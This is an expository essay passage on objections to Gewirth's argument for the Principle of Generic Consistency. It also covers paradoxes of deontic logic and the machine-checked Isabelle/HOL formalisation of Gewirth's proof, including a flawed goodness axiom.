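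Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that if wanting freedom were enough to give Ruth a right to it, she should also claim a right to succeed in her particular projects, such as winning the tournament, because she wants that just as much. Beyleveld replies that Ruth's claim rests on a principle of instrumental reason rather than on what she wants. The principle is that anyone who pursues an end ought to pursue the necessary means or give up the end. Ruth therefore ought to defend her freedom whatever her purposes are, whereas winning is only one purpose she happens to have. This separates freedom from winning, but a principle about what Ruth ought to do doesn't by itself establish what Carl ought to do, as her right is supposed to.

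Williams also suggested that Ruth could want Carl not to interfere and yet decline to lay down a rule, regarding interference as neither permissible nor impermissible. Beyleveld replies that she is required to oppose interference, and that only regarding it as impermissible would require this. Ruth's game with Carl seems to be a counterexample. She has good reason to stop him from attacking her king even though he is entitled to attack it. Her purpose is enough to make her resist, so she needs no view about what he may do.

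Beyleveld has another argument for the same step. If Ruth became completely impartial and treated Carl's need for freedom exactly as she must treat her own, she would have to grant Carl a right to freedom. Beyleveld reasons that since impartiality merely transfers her attitude from herself to Carl, the attitude must have been a claim to a right all along. But impartiality may add something to the attitude. If Ruth is hungry, she has a reason to buy herself dinner, and if she were impartial, she would have a reason to buy Carl dinner when he is hungry. It doesn't follow that her own hunger was ever a claim that somebody owed her dinner.

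### Whether an amoralist can stop at step 4

An amoralist acts for purposes but recognises no moral obligations. Golding argues that such a person need not deny that she has rights, because she can avoid the vocabulary of rights, and so Gewirth's proof by contradiction cannot begin. Gewirth had raised this objection to his own argument in 1978, and he concedes that it would be conclusive if an amoralist could do without all "ought" concepts.

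He argues that she can't. Suppose Ruth is an amoralist with a peanut allergy who has eaten the wrong biscuit, and only her adrenaline pen will save her. If she is minimally rational and wants to live, she must accept "I ought to use the pen". Gewirth thinks she must then accept "I ought to be free to use the pen", and therefore "everyone else ought at least to refrain from stopping me". Her only reason for using the pen is to stay alive, so she must also accept that everyone else ought to refrain from interfering with her basic well-being. She must therefore see this as something they owe her, and so as something she has a right to.

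It is hard to refuse the first "ought", that Ruth ought to use the pen because she wants to live. The argument is harder to accept when it moves from what Ruth ought to do to what other people ought to do. If Carl would rather she died, nothing in her reasoning gives him a reason to stand aside. Gewirth replies that Ruth can address a demand to Carl without supposing that he will accept it, just as slaves can claim a right to freedom against masters who reject the claim. This is a good answer to another of Golding's objections, that amoralists can begin to talk about rights only once they have agreed to cooperate. But slaves who claim that right usually think their masters are wronging them. An amoralist doesn't think anyone is wronging her, so she can demand that Carl keep away without believing that he owes it to her.

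David Enoch (2006) raised a doubt that applies to every step. Even if being an agent commits Ruth to certain principles, why should she care, unless she has a separate reason to value being an agent? Beyleveld answers that the question is incoherent, because to ask it Ruth must attribute motives for action to herself while implying that she is not an agent. Beyleveld may be right, but his answer will not persuade Nozick's person who doesn't mind being called irrational.

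### From Ruth's right to everyone's

Suppose Ruth does have to claim a right. By step 5, she must claim it for as long as she is an agent, however badly she plays. She therefore can't say that she has it because she is the best player in town, since she would then have to admit that she would lose it if her play got worse. Being an agent must be a sufficient reason for having the right, and Carl is an agent too. In a passage that Bauhn quotes, Gewirth concludes that the agent "logically must accept the generalization" to all prospective agents with purposes.

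This is also Gewirth's answer to Richard Friedman, who thought an agent could base her rights on merit and so claim more than others. Arval Morris worried that abler agents would end up with greater rights. Gewirth replies that the right depends on having purposes one wants to fulfil, which does not come in degrees.

Williams accepts the final inference, that if agency alone gives Ruth her right, it gives Carl his too. To this extent universalising is a matter of logic, and the dispute is about what Ruth has to universalise. Beyleveld distinguishes distributive universalisation, in which Carl must claim a right for himself just as Ruth does for herself, from collective universalisation, in which Ruth must also treat Carl's claim as binding on her. The PGC needs the collective version, but the parallel between Ruth and Carl seems to support only the distributive one. In a chess game, Ruth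 can agree that Carl ought to attack her king if he wants to win, but this gives her no reason to help him.

Williams makes the general point that one person's reasons for doing something are not in themselves reasons for anyone else to do anything. *Reason and Morality: A Critique of Alan Gewirth's Argument for an Egalitarian Morality* likewise argues that the step relies on a controversial view of reasons for action, and that nobody can defend this view against its main rival without begging the question.

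Beyleveld discusses two more precise versions of the worry. He attributes the first to J. Scheuermann, who holds that "Ruth is an agent" can mean either that she belongs to the class of agents or that she is the particular agent who values Ruth's purposes. Ruth has to defend her freedom only in the second sense, which doesn't apply to Carl. In the second version, Andrew Chitty argues that the generalised principle would protect Carl's freedom only as far as *Ruth's* will requires. Beyleveld replies to both that Ruth can't understand herself as the particular agent she is without understanding herself as an agent. Whatever she must claim, she must claim because she is an agent, and Carl's claim has the same basis. That is probably true, but it may not be enough to answer them, since two thirsty travellers can have the same basis for wanting the last bottle of water without either having a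 reason to hand it over.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "right", which has to mean the same thing in steps 5 and 13. If it means that an agent's needs require others not to interfere, step 5 is easy to accept, but step 13 gives Carl a right that Ruth can acknowledge and disregard. If it means that others really owe the agent their non-interference, step 13 binds Ruth, but a need no longer seems enough to establish step 5. Beyleveld answers that the need determines only what Ruth claims a right to. She has to claim a right at all because no agent who understands herself can avoid it, and he thinks this makes the claim more than self-interest.

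Philosophers still dispute whether an unavoidable claim is therefore binding on others. Beyleveld reports in his retrospect that most critics accept the instrumental requirement on Ruth but reject the step to Carl's rights. He also argues, without relying on that step, that anyone who already believes that all agents deserve equal concern and respect must accept the PGC. This weaker result is much easier to defend, but it gives the amoralist, whom Gewirth set out to convince, no reason to accept the PGC.

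### What the PGC requires

The PGC requires rather little for a supreme principle of morality. It contains no general theory of what is valuable, and neither player has to share the other's purposes or make the other happy. Carl may hope that Ruth loses, beat her in 20 moves and tell her that chess is a waste of time. Mainly, they must not interfere with each other's freedom and well-being, so Carl may not lock Ruth in, poison her or lie to her about the starting time. On Beyleveld's reading, she can release him from these duties if she chooses.

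Agents also have a limited duty to help people who cannot secure their freedom and well-being by their own efforts, when they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves. If Carl collapses on the way to the tournament, Ruth must call an ambulance even if she misses her first game. Gewirth ranks goods by how necessary they are for action, and Carl's life is far more necessary than Ruth's place in the tournament.

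Even philosophers who accept the argument disagree about how far this duty goes. Beyleveld cites Roger Pilon as a defender of Gewirth who rejects positive rights (rights to other people's help). Gewirth used the PGC in *The Community of Rights* (1996) to justify a supportive state and rights to economic democracy.

They also disagree about who has the rights. Gewirth held that beings who fall short of full agency have generic rights in proportion to how close they come to it. Beyleveld thinks that only agents have these rights, but that agents have some duties to other beings as a precaution. Ruth can never be certain that Carl is an agent, only that he behaves like one. She violates the PGC if she wrongly treats him as a mere object, but not if she wrongly treats him as an agent. Beyleveld concludes that she must treat whatever behaves like an agent as an agent.

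The PGC also does not specify what freedom and well-being consist of for a particular agent. Beyleveld leaves this to the application of the principle, because it depends on facts such as an agent's biology. Human beings need air of a certain composition, but other agents might not. Peanuts are healthy food for most people but can kill someone who is allergic to them. The PGC forbids Carl to poison Ruth, but he has to learn from another source that a peanut biscuit would poison her.

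## Logics of obligation and their paradoxes

Gewirth's argument depends on the words "ought", "may" and "right", and a prover can't use them without exact rules. Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, supplies such rules. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic (SDL), can be stated in a few lines but gives wrong results in some ordinary situations. Many later systems are attempts to repair it.

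### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds an operator O to the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". Op means that p ought to be the case. Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, and permitted if its negation is not obligatory.

The models are like those for the robot and the locked ward, except that the arrows from a world now lead to ideal worlds, in which everything that ought to be the case is the case. Op is true if p is true in all of them. Every world has at least one such arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists three principles specific to SDL:

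- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "if p, then q" ought to be true and p ought to be true, then q ought to be true.
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if the logic proves p, it also proves Op.

D holds because there is at least one ideal world, and p can't be both true and false there. Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, so the robot ought to be either in Ward 3 or not in Ward 3, which is odd but harmless by itself.

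Necessitation and K together imply that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, a rule often called inheritance. If q follows logically from p, then p → q is a theorem, so necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq.

### Ross's paradox

In 1941 Alf Ross described a case that makes inheritance look wrong. In it, you ought to post a letter (Om). The formula m → (m ∨ b), "if you post the letter, you post it or burn it", is a logical truth. Necessitation gives O(m → (m ∨ b)), and K then gives Om → O(m ∨ b). So you ought to post the letter or burn it, and you can fulfil that obligation by burning it.

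Some logicians see no real problem with inferring "you must post the letter or burn it" from "you must post the letter". Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that the conclusion sounds wrong only because nobody would say it when they know you have to post the letter. The original obligation also still holds, so anyone who burns the letter has violated it. This is a good defence as long as the agent has both obligations. But if a program derives obligations and passes only some of them to a planner, the planner might receive only "post it or burn it". It could then burn the letter and have a valid proof that it met the obligation it was given.

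Inheritance also leads to Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox. If it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed, then it ought to be that Smith has been robbed. Logicians who find this unacceptable give up inheritance. One way is to attach an explicit list of propositions to each world and count p as obligatory only if it is on the list. The logician can then decide which obligations imply others.

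### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm's example of 1963 does more damage:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Their most direct translations are Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. By K, the second gives Og → Ot, which together with the first gives Ot, so Jones ought to tell. The third and fourth give O¬t, so he ought not to tell. D rules out having both obligations, so the four formulas are inconsistent.

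Other translations avoid the contradiction but lose information. We could write the third sentence as O(¬g → ¬t). But Jones goes in every ideal world, so any statement that begins "if he doesn't go" is trivially true there. Both this formula and O(¬g → t) therefore follow from Og, so neither gives Jones any guidance. We could instead write the second sentence as g → Ot, but this follows from ¬g, because SDL counts a conditional as true whenever its if-part is false. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, showed how to detect all three defects with an automated prover, using a similar example about theft and punishment.

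Giving up axiom D doesn't help either, because Ot and O¬t together make everything obligatory. For any q, t → (¬t → q) is a logical truth, so Oq follows from Ot and O¬t by necessitation and two uses of K.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force because another obligation has been violated. Rules for machines contain many of these, because they must still guide a system after something has gone wrong. Suppose the hospital's robot ought to stay out of Ward 3. If it stays out, it ought to carry on with its deliveries, and if it goes in, it ought to stop and wait for disinfection. If a porter then pushes it into the ward, it follows in SDL that the robot ought both to carry on and to stop. From this a prover can derive that any action is obligatory and that any action is forbidden. A program that checks the robot's actions against the rules is then useless,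 while the robot may be carrying an infection.

Laws have the same structure. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, finds it in Article 20 of the Act. Providers must make sure their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, and they must correct, withdraw, disable or recall any that don't.

### Obligations with a condition

Dyadic deontic logics treat "given that Jones stays at home, he ought not to tell" as a single unit, O(¬t|¬g), instead of building it from an "if" and an "ought". In Lennart Åqvist's system E, a model ranks worlds from better to worse. O(B|A) is true if B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. The unconditional OB means that B is true in the best worlds overall.

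Suppose the best world is the one in which Jones goes and tells, the second best is the one in which he stays at home and says nothing, and the other two are worse. He ought to go, because he goes in the best world. Given that he goes, he ought to tell, and given that he stays at home, he ought not to tell. These obligations are all consistent with his staying at home.

The drawback is that O(¬t|¬g) and the fact that Jones is at home no longer imply O¬t, a step called factual detachment. System E allows only deontic detachment, which derives Ot from Og and O(t|g), because allowing both would bring back the contradiction. So the only unconditional conclusion about telling is that Jones ought to tell, which is true of the best world but bad advice for someone staying at home.

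In 1984, James Forrester described a problem with unrestricted factual detachment. If a man is going to kill his mother, he ought to do it gently. With detachment, this rule and the fact that he is going to kill her imply that he has a duty to kill her gently. That conclusion is morally unacceptable, because he can still leave her alone. Many logicians therefore allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can still change it.

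### The data-protection example

Benzmüller and colleagues tested both logics on a case based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation:

1. Companies must process personal data lawfully.
2. If a company has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed them lawfully, it must keep them.
4. A company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The first two rules come from the regulation, and the third might come from a contract with the customer. In the SDL version, provers derived both that the company ought to erase Peter's data and that it ought not to. One of them proved a contradiction within milliseconds. The provers could also derive the unrelated conclusion that somebody ought to kill Mary.

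With system E, the model finder Nitpick found a situation in which all the sentences are true, and a counterexample showing that the duty to kill Mary does not follow from them. The provers ran out of time without finding a contradiction. System E in its basic form is decidable, but the example needs a stronger version that can express statements about all data.

Engineers still have to include the relevant conditions in their query, or they may get a correct proof of the wrong duty. In the best worlds, the company processes Peter's data lawfully and therefore keeps them, so system E proves an unconditional duty to *keep* the data. It proves the duty to erase them only if the query includes the condition that the company processed them unlawfully.

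### Carmo and Jones's logic

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a logic that keeps track of what is settled. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, describe its models. Each world has a set of actual versions, which are the ways things can still turn out, and a larger set of potential versions, which also includes what could have happened if the agents had decided differently. A function called ob takes a context, which is a set of worlds, and returns the propositions that are obligatory in that context. It must meet five conditions:

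1. The impossible is never obligatory.
2. If two propositions are true in the same worlds of the context, both are obligatory there or neither is.
3. If an agent can fulfil several obligations together, fulfilling them all is obligatory.
4. If B is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either B is true or the narrower context doesn't apply.
5. An obligation carries over to any narrower context in which the agent can still fulfil it.

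O(B|A) means that B is obligatory in the context of all the worlds where A is true. B is *actually* obligatory if it is obligatory in the context of the actual versions and false in at least one of them. *Ideal* obligation is defined the same way, but with potential versions instead of actual ones.

Suppose Jones has decided to stay at home. He stays at home in all the actual versions but tells in only some of them, so the third of Chisholm's sentences gives him an actual obligation not to tell. The potential versions include versions in which he goes. His duty to go and his duty to tell if he goes combine, by conditions 2 to 4, into an ideal obligation to go and tell. The two obligations are of different kinds, so they don't contradict each other.

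The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* objects that this makes it too easy to escape a duty. Once Jones decides to stay home, his actual obligation is to keep quiet, even though he can still change his mind and go. If only actual obligations guide action, an agent could avoid any limit by deciding to violate it. Engineers could prevent this in a machine by treating as fixed only what the machine can no longer change, regardless of what its planner has decided.

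*Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010) objects to an odd obligation of the form that condition 4 produces, to "either do both, or don't water the plants". A more serious problem arises when conditions 4 and 5 work together. Benzmüller and colleagues credit Kjos-Hanssen with finding a limitation of the logic, and the conflict between these two conditions shows up in Jones's case with only one premise, that he ought to go:

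- Consider just two worlds, one in which he goes and tells and one in which he stays at home and tells. By condition 5 he still ought to go, so the first world is obligatory.
- Now add the world in which he stays at home and says nothing. By condition 4 it is obligatory that he either goes and tells or stays at home and says nothing.
- Remove the world in which he goes. He can still fulfil this obligation, so by condition 5 it remains in force, and the only way to fulfil it is to say nothing.

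So if Jones stays at home, he ought not to tell. But if we swap the two worlds in which he stays at home, the same steps prove that he ought to tell. The proof works for any act, so once an agent has violated an obligation, everything it can still either do or not do is both obligatory and forbidden. A model finder won't detect this, because no formal contradiction arises when condition 3 combines only obligations that an agent can fulfil together. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) calls the logic robust in contrary-to-duty cases, which is true only in the sense that it stays consistent. Carmo and Jones published a revised version of the logic in 2022. The machine-checked version of Gewirth's argument, from 2019, uses an extension of the earlier logic.

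### Agents, exceptions and time

Even a logic that handles violations perfectly would leave out much of what real rules contain. Lawniczak examined the AI Act and found duties that fall on particular agents, duties that depend on what an agent believes, deadlines, exceptions, and vague expressions such as "strictly necessary", often with several of these in one sentence.

Agency matters a lot for limits on machines. "The robot ought not to open the ward door" concerns only what the robot does. "The robot ought to see to it that the door stays shut" is a much stronger requirement, which the robot might fulfil by locking out the nurses. STIT logics (short for "sees to it that") can distinguish between the two, but SDL can't.

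John Horty used a STIT logic to show that what ought to be is different from what an agent ought to do. Suppose an agent with $5 can keep it or gamble, and gambling will either double the money or lose it all. In the best world, the agent gambles and wins, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. But nobody who didn't know the odds would advise the agent to gamble.

Input/output logic represents a norm as a pair (a, b), meaning "if a, then b is required", and derives obligations from the norms and given facts without using possible worlds. This makes factual detachment central and allows for several kinds of permission. But its obligations are outputs rather than statements, so it is unclear what "it is permitted that it is obligatory that p" would mean.

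Defeasible logics handle exceptions by withdrawing a conclusion when new facts count against it. They have to distinguish defeating a norm from violating it. An ambulance that goes through a red light falls under an exception, but a driver who does so by mistake violates the rule. Daniel Bonevac's defeasible treatment of Chisholm's paradox arguably blurs this distinction, because once Jones stays at home, the logic can no longer derive the duty he would have had if he had gone. An audit of a machine that reasoned this way could miss some of its violations.

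Deontic temporal logics add operators such as "before", "until" and "always". They can describe obligations that begin, expire or have deadlines.

| Logic | What it expresses | What it costs to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (STIT) | Who must see to what | Versions with time apparently have only infinite models, and current model finders for HOL search only finite ones |
| Input/output | Norms as explicit rules, and kinds of permission | Provers need a special encoding because norms have no truth values, and early experiments covered only two of the logic's operations |
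| Defeasible | Exceptions and priorities | One new fact can cancel a conclusion, so a program must also check that no exception applies |
| Deontic temporal | Deadlines, order and duration | A program must reason about whole histories, and endless ones can require infinite models |

STIT logic causes practical problems as well as theoretical ones. When Lawniczak encoded a version with time, provers could derive most of its axioms, but Nitpick found no model, so its consistency remained unconfirmed. Lawniczak also added simpler agency operators to Carmo and Jones's logic. Nitpick found models with at most two possible worlds when each type of agent had its own operator, but only one-world models when there was a single, more flexible operator. In the single-operator version, contrary-to-duty obligations again caused problems.

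### Conflicts, degrees and probabilities

Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, in *Deontic Logic*, treat conflicts between norms as a separate problem from violations. Suppose a patient in Ward 3 urgently needs a medicine that only the robot can bring. The robot then ought both to go in and to stay out, even though it has not yet violated any norm.

SDL rules out such conflicts with D, and without D any such conflict makes everything obligatory. Conflict-tolerant logics avoid this by giving up another principle, such as inheritance or the step from Op and Oq to O(p ∧ q), but they then lose harmless inferences as well. If the robot also ought to visit the pharmacy, and ought to collect a parcel if it does, it no longer follows in these logics that it ought to collect the parcel. Adaptive logics improve on this by suspending the principles only for obligations that actually conflict, but they don't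 determine whether the robot should go in.

Some logicians reply that they never meant SDL to determine this. W. D. Ross, who is not the Ross of the paradox, distinguished prima facie obligations, which other obligations can override, from what someone ought to do all things considered. If SDL describes only the final verdict, it is right to exclude conflicts, but someone has to resolve them before the logic applies. Other logicians resolve conflicts within the logic by giving norms priorities or, as Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) mention, by using formal argumentation. In formal argumentation, a program works out which arguments survive the attacks of others. These methods can determine which norm prevails only after somebody has ranked the norms, and there may be no way to rank two equally serious promises.

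A well-known puzzle about miners shows that probabilities raise a similar difficulty. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is rising, and the rescuers can block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. In the best world the rescuers block the right shaft, so a logic that considers only the best worlds implies that they ought to block one. But if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves only five on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither. Judged by the average number of survivors, they should block a shaft only if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it, and the O operator of SDL cannot express such a threshold.

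Logicians have begun to add the missing numbers. Horty has proposed a STIT logic for obligations that depend on what an agent knows, and de Wit presents a defeasible dyadic logic with probabilities in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023). For vague expressions, Lawniczak suggests fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, but has not yet tested it on the AI Act. With such a logic, a prover could check that sending the robot into Ward 3 follows from a given infection risk and threshold, but the hospital would still have to estimate the risk and choose the threshold.

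## The machine-checked version of Gewirth's argument

Kornai asked in 2014 for a version of Gewirth's argument that a computer could check, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller supplied one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018). They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to derive from nine axioms that every PPA has a right to freedom and well-being, and Isabelle accepts every step. However, one of the axioms is much stronger than it looks. It implies both that it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with an agent's well-being and that it ought to be the case that somebody does. The fault is easy to repair, and the repaired proof shows where Gewirth's argument needs premises that his critics reject.

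### Writing one logic inside another

HOL has no symbols for "possibly" or "ought". A semantic embedding adds them by definition. HOL is a logic of functions, in which λx. x + 1, for example, stands for the function that adds one to its input. It can therefore represent a sentence as a function that takes a world and returns true or false. Benzmüller and colleagues define "possibly" as follows:

◇ = λφ. λw. ∃v. (R w v ∧ φ v)

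This function takes a sentence φ and a world w. It returns the statement that an arrow (R) leads from w to some world v where φ is true.

In the hospital robot's model, W was the sentence "the robot is in the ward". To work out whether ◇W is true at Corridor, a prover replaces ◇ with its definition and fills in the inputs one at a time:

- (◇W) Corridor
- (λw. ∃v. (R w v ∧ W v)) Corridor
- ∃v. (R Corridor v ∧ W v)

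The last line means that an arrow leads from Corridor to a world where the robot is in the ward. It contains no modal operator, so any prover for HOL can work on it. Isabelle hides these conversions by default, and users can write ◇W as they would on paper.

An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues require a proof of this for every logic they embed, and they have one for Carmo and Jones's logic of obligation. The Gewirth proof uses an extension of that logic. The extension's source file, *Theory CJDDLplus*, includes checks in which Isabelle proves theorems from Carmo and Jones's paper and the model finder Nitpick refutes formulas that ought to fail.

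### LogiKEy

The proof is a case study for LogiKEy, Benzmüller and colleagues' framework for building ethical and legal reasoners. LogiKEy has three layers. The first contains logics and combinations of logics, the second contains ethical or legal theories written in those logics, and the third contains applications, such as a component that checks what a smart home does with personal data. If a theory needs something its logic cannot express, the engineers change the logic. Work on Gewirth's argument began at the second layer but required a new combination of logics at the first, because the argument uses both "ought" and "I".

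The formalization mainly uses Isabelle/HOL, whose Sledgehammer tool passes conjectures to automated provers. Leo-III, a separate automated prover for HOL, accepts formulas of Carmo and Jones's logic directly. Nunchaku, one of Isabelle's two model finders, found no model of the extended logic, but the other, Nitpick, found one, which the researchers thought rather surprising.

Benzmüller and colleagues answer the objection that HOL is undecidable by arguing that embedding an easy problem in it does not make the problem hard. For example, the claim that □(φ ∧ ψ) is true at every world becomes ∀w. ∀v. (¬R w v ∨ (φ v ∧ ψ v)). This formula belongs to the guarded fragment, a decidable part of logic, and the HOL provers pass such problems to specialised solvers. They add that an expressive language is worth using despite being undecidable, because nobody yet knows which deontic logic is best and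 engineers need to be able to try several.

This reply works for simple rules, but Gewirth's argument is about all purposes and all properties, which takes it outside the decidable fragments of logic. An ordinary laptop can verify the finished proof in under a second, but undecidability limits the search for proofs, not the checking of them. The search did fail once, when Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried a weaker version of their axiom about interference and their tools could neither prove nor refute the conclusion.

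### Contexts and the word "I"

Gewirth's argument is in the first person, and "I need my freedom" means something different when Ruth says it and when Carl does. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller handle this with a theory by the philosopher David Kaplan. Their formalization has three basic types of object: worlds (w), individuals (e) and contexts (c). A context determines who is speaking and in which world, so "I" in context C refers to the speaker, Agent(C). The meaning of a sentence is a function that takes a context and a world and returns true or false. Purposes have the same type, so Ruth's purpose in entering the tournament is the state of affairs in which she wins.

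Kaplan counts a sentence as valid if it is true in every context at the world of that context. "I am the one speaking" is valid because nobody can say it falsely, but it is not necessary in the ordinary sense, because the speaker could have kept quiet. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use this notion, called indexical validity, to represent what Gewirth thinks every agent must accept from their own point of view. They write □ᴰφ for "φ is true in every context". Since □ᴰφ is about all contexts, it has the same truth value at every world.

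The remaining operators come from Carmo and Jones. ◇ₚφ means that φ is true in some potential version of the world, and ◇ₐφ means that φ is true in some actual version, so it can still come true. Oᵢφ is their ideal obligation, which holds only if φ is false in at least one potential version.

### Two definitions and nine axioms

An agent is anyone who acts on some purpose:

- PPA x ≡ ∃E. ActsOnPurpose x E

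An individual has a claim right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with their having it:

- RightTo x φ ≡ Oᵢ(∀y. ¬InterferesWith y (φ x))

FWB stands for having freedom and well-being. Three axioms are close to Gewirth's own premises:

- ActsOnPurpose x P → Good x P. Whatever someone acts for is good, as far as they are concerned.
- (Good x P ∧ NeedsForPurpose x M P) → Good x (M x). If a purpose is good for someone, so is whatever they need for it.
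- NeedsForPurpose x FWB P. Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.

In Carmo and Jones's logic, nothing impossible or unavoidable can be obligatory. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore state that freedom and well-being are neither:

- ◇ₚ(FWB x). Everyone could have freedom and well-being.
- ◇ₚ¬(FWB x). Everyone could lack them.

They had to add the other four to make the argument valid:

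- *Essence:* PPA x → □ᴰ(PPA x). Anyone who is an agent in one context is an agent in all of them.
- *Goodness:* ◇ₚφ → O(φ | □ᴰ Good x φ). If φ is possible, then φ ought to be the case given that φ is necessarily good for x.
- *Ability:* Oᵢφ → Oᵢ(◇ₐφ). If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- *Interference:* (∃y. InterferesWith y φ) ↔ ¬◇ₐφ. Somebody interferes with φ exactly when φ is no longer possible.

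The essence axiom implies that if Carl counts himself as an agent, then Carl is also an agent from Ruth's point of view. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this as a kind of ability to recognise other agents. Kornai worried that an AGI might fail to recognise people as agents. The axiom does not help with that, because it assumes that agents agree about who is an agent and gives no method for finding out.

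The ability axiom strengthens the principle that "ought" implies "can". It has support in *Reason and Morality*, where Gewirth writes that someone who ought to do something ought also to be free to do it. According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Gewirth had not considered the premises about goodness, ability and interference.

### The derivation

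The proof has ten steps if Ruth is the speaker:

1. ActsOnPurpose Ruth E. Ruth acts to win the tournament. By definition, she is a PPA.
2. Good Ruth E. Winning is good, as far as she is concerned.
3. NeedsForPurpose Ruth FWB P, for every P. She needs freedom and well-being whatever she wants.
4. In every context, there is some purpose that is good for Ruth and for which she needs freedom and well-being.
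5. □ᴰ Good Ruth (FWB Ruth). Her freedom and well-being are therefore necessarily good for her.
6. O(FWB Ruth | □ᴰ Good Ruth (FWB Ruth)). By the goodness axiom, she ought to have them given that they are necessarily good for her.
7. Oᵢ(FWB Ruth). They are necessarily good for her, and she could either have them or lack them, so she ought to have them.
8. Oᵢ(◇ₐ FWB Ruth). By the ability axiom, it ought to be possible for her to have them.
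9. Oᵢ(∀y. ¬InterferesWith y (FWB Ruth)). By the interference axiom, it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them.
10. RightTo Ruth FWB. This is the definition of a claim right.

Isabelle then drops the assumption in step 1. If Ruth acts on any purpose, she has the right, so she has it if she is a PPA.

The 2018 version concluded that this is true of whoever is speaking:

- *Weak version:* in every context C, PPA (Agent C) → RightTo (Agent C) FWB.

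Ruth can truly say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being", and so can Carl. In April 2019, according to the proof's publication history, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger theorem:

- *Strong version:* in every context, ∀x. PPA x → RightTo x FWB.

Ruth can now also truly say that Carl has the right. The weak version resembles Beyleveld's distributive universalisation, in which each agent claims a right of their own, while the PGC needs something like the strong version. Philosophers have argued about this step for decades, but the two proofs in the source file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, are almost identical. The second replaces the speaker with an arbitrary individual.

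### An axiom that makes everything obligatory

Step 4 ought to depend on steps 1 and 2, because Ruth's purposes make her well-being good. But the proof derives it from the goodness axiom and the fact that she *could* have well-being. Nothing after step 2 uses the assumption that Ruth is an agent, so an individual that never acted on any purpose would have the same right.

The reason is how the goodness axiom interacts with Carmo and Jones's logic. Under the axiom, any possible φ is obligatory given that φ is necessarily good for x. In the logic, an obligation can hold only given a condition that is true at some world, since nothing is obligatory in an empty set of worlds. The condition here, □ᴰ Good x φ, is true everywhere or nowhere, so it must be true everywhere. Every possible state of affairs is therefore necessarily good for everyone, and ought to be the case.

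The axioms imply that whatever could be either true or false is both obligatory and forbidden. For example, Carl could lose his well-being, so they imply that losing it would be good for both him and Ruth. They imply both Oᵢ(FWB Carl) and Oᵢ(¬FWB Carl). Because somebody could interfere with Carl's well-being, they also imply that somebody ought to interfere with it.

Nitpick reported no inconsistency because the logic never combines obligations that cannot be fulfilled together. The axioms would be inconsistent in Carmo and Jones's 1997 system, which lacked this restriction. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the goodness axiom as "the weakest implicit premise we could come up with", but they do not mention in their commentary that it makes everything good.

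Moving the condition repairs the axiom:

- ◇ₚφ ∧ □ᴰ Good x φ → O(φ | □ᴰ Good x φ)

This version applies only to things that really are necessarily good for x. Step 4 now depends on Ruth being an agent. By the essence axiom, she is an agent in every context, so in every context she has some purpose that is good for her and for which she needs freedom and well-being. The remaining steps are still valid. A model with two worlds shows that it no longer follows that anyone ought to lose their well-being. Ruth is well in the first world and not in the second, and the only thing to avoid is the second.

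Even the repaired axiom gives some agents more than Gewirth intended. Zeke, Regan's worshipper of Baal, has the same purpose in every context. His rituals are therefore necessarily good for him, so they ought to take place and nobody ought to interfere with them. Williams objected that Gewirth's reasoning would give agents a right to succeed in their particular projects. With the repaired axiom, it does so for any agent whose project never changes, which would include an AGI with one fixed goal.

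### An "ought" that belongs to nobody

The goodness axiom moves from what is good *for Ruth* to what ought to be the case, where the "ought" is not relative to any individual. Gewirth's critics dispute this step. In the formal version, once Ruth reaches step 7, her well-being ought to be the case for Carl as much as for her, long before the argument mentions other agents.

A version that tracked whose "ought" it was would have a separate operator for each person, such as O-Ruth for what ought to be the case by the standard of Ruth's needs. The proof would then show that O-Ruth forbids interference with Ruth and that O-Carl forbids interference with Carl, but not that O-Ruth forbids interference with Carl. The strong theorem would fail and only a variant of the weak one would hold, roughly as Williams predicted.

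This explains why Isabelle can prove the step from "I" to everyone so easily. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller emphasise that they take this step on purely logical grounds, without a universal moral principle, as Gewirth required. The step itself is purely logical, but the goodness axiom had already made the "ought" it generalises impersonal.

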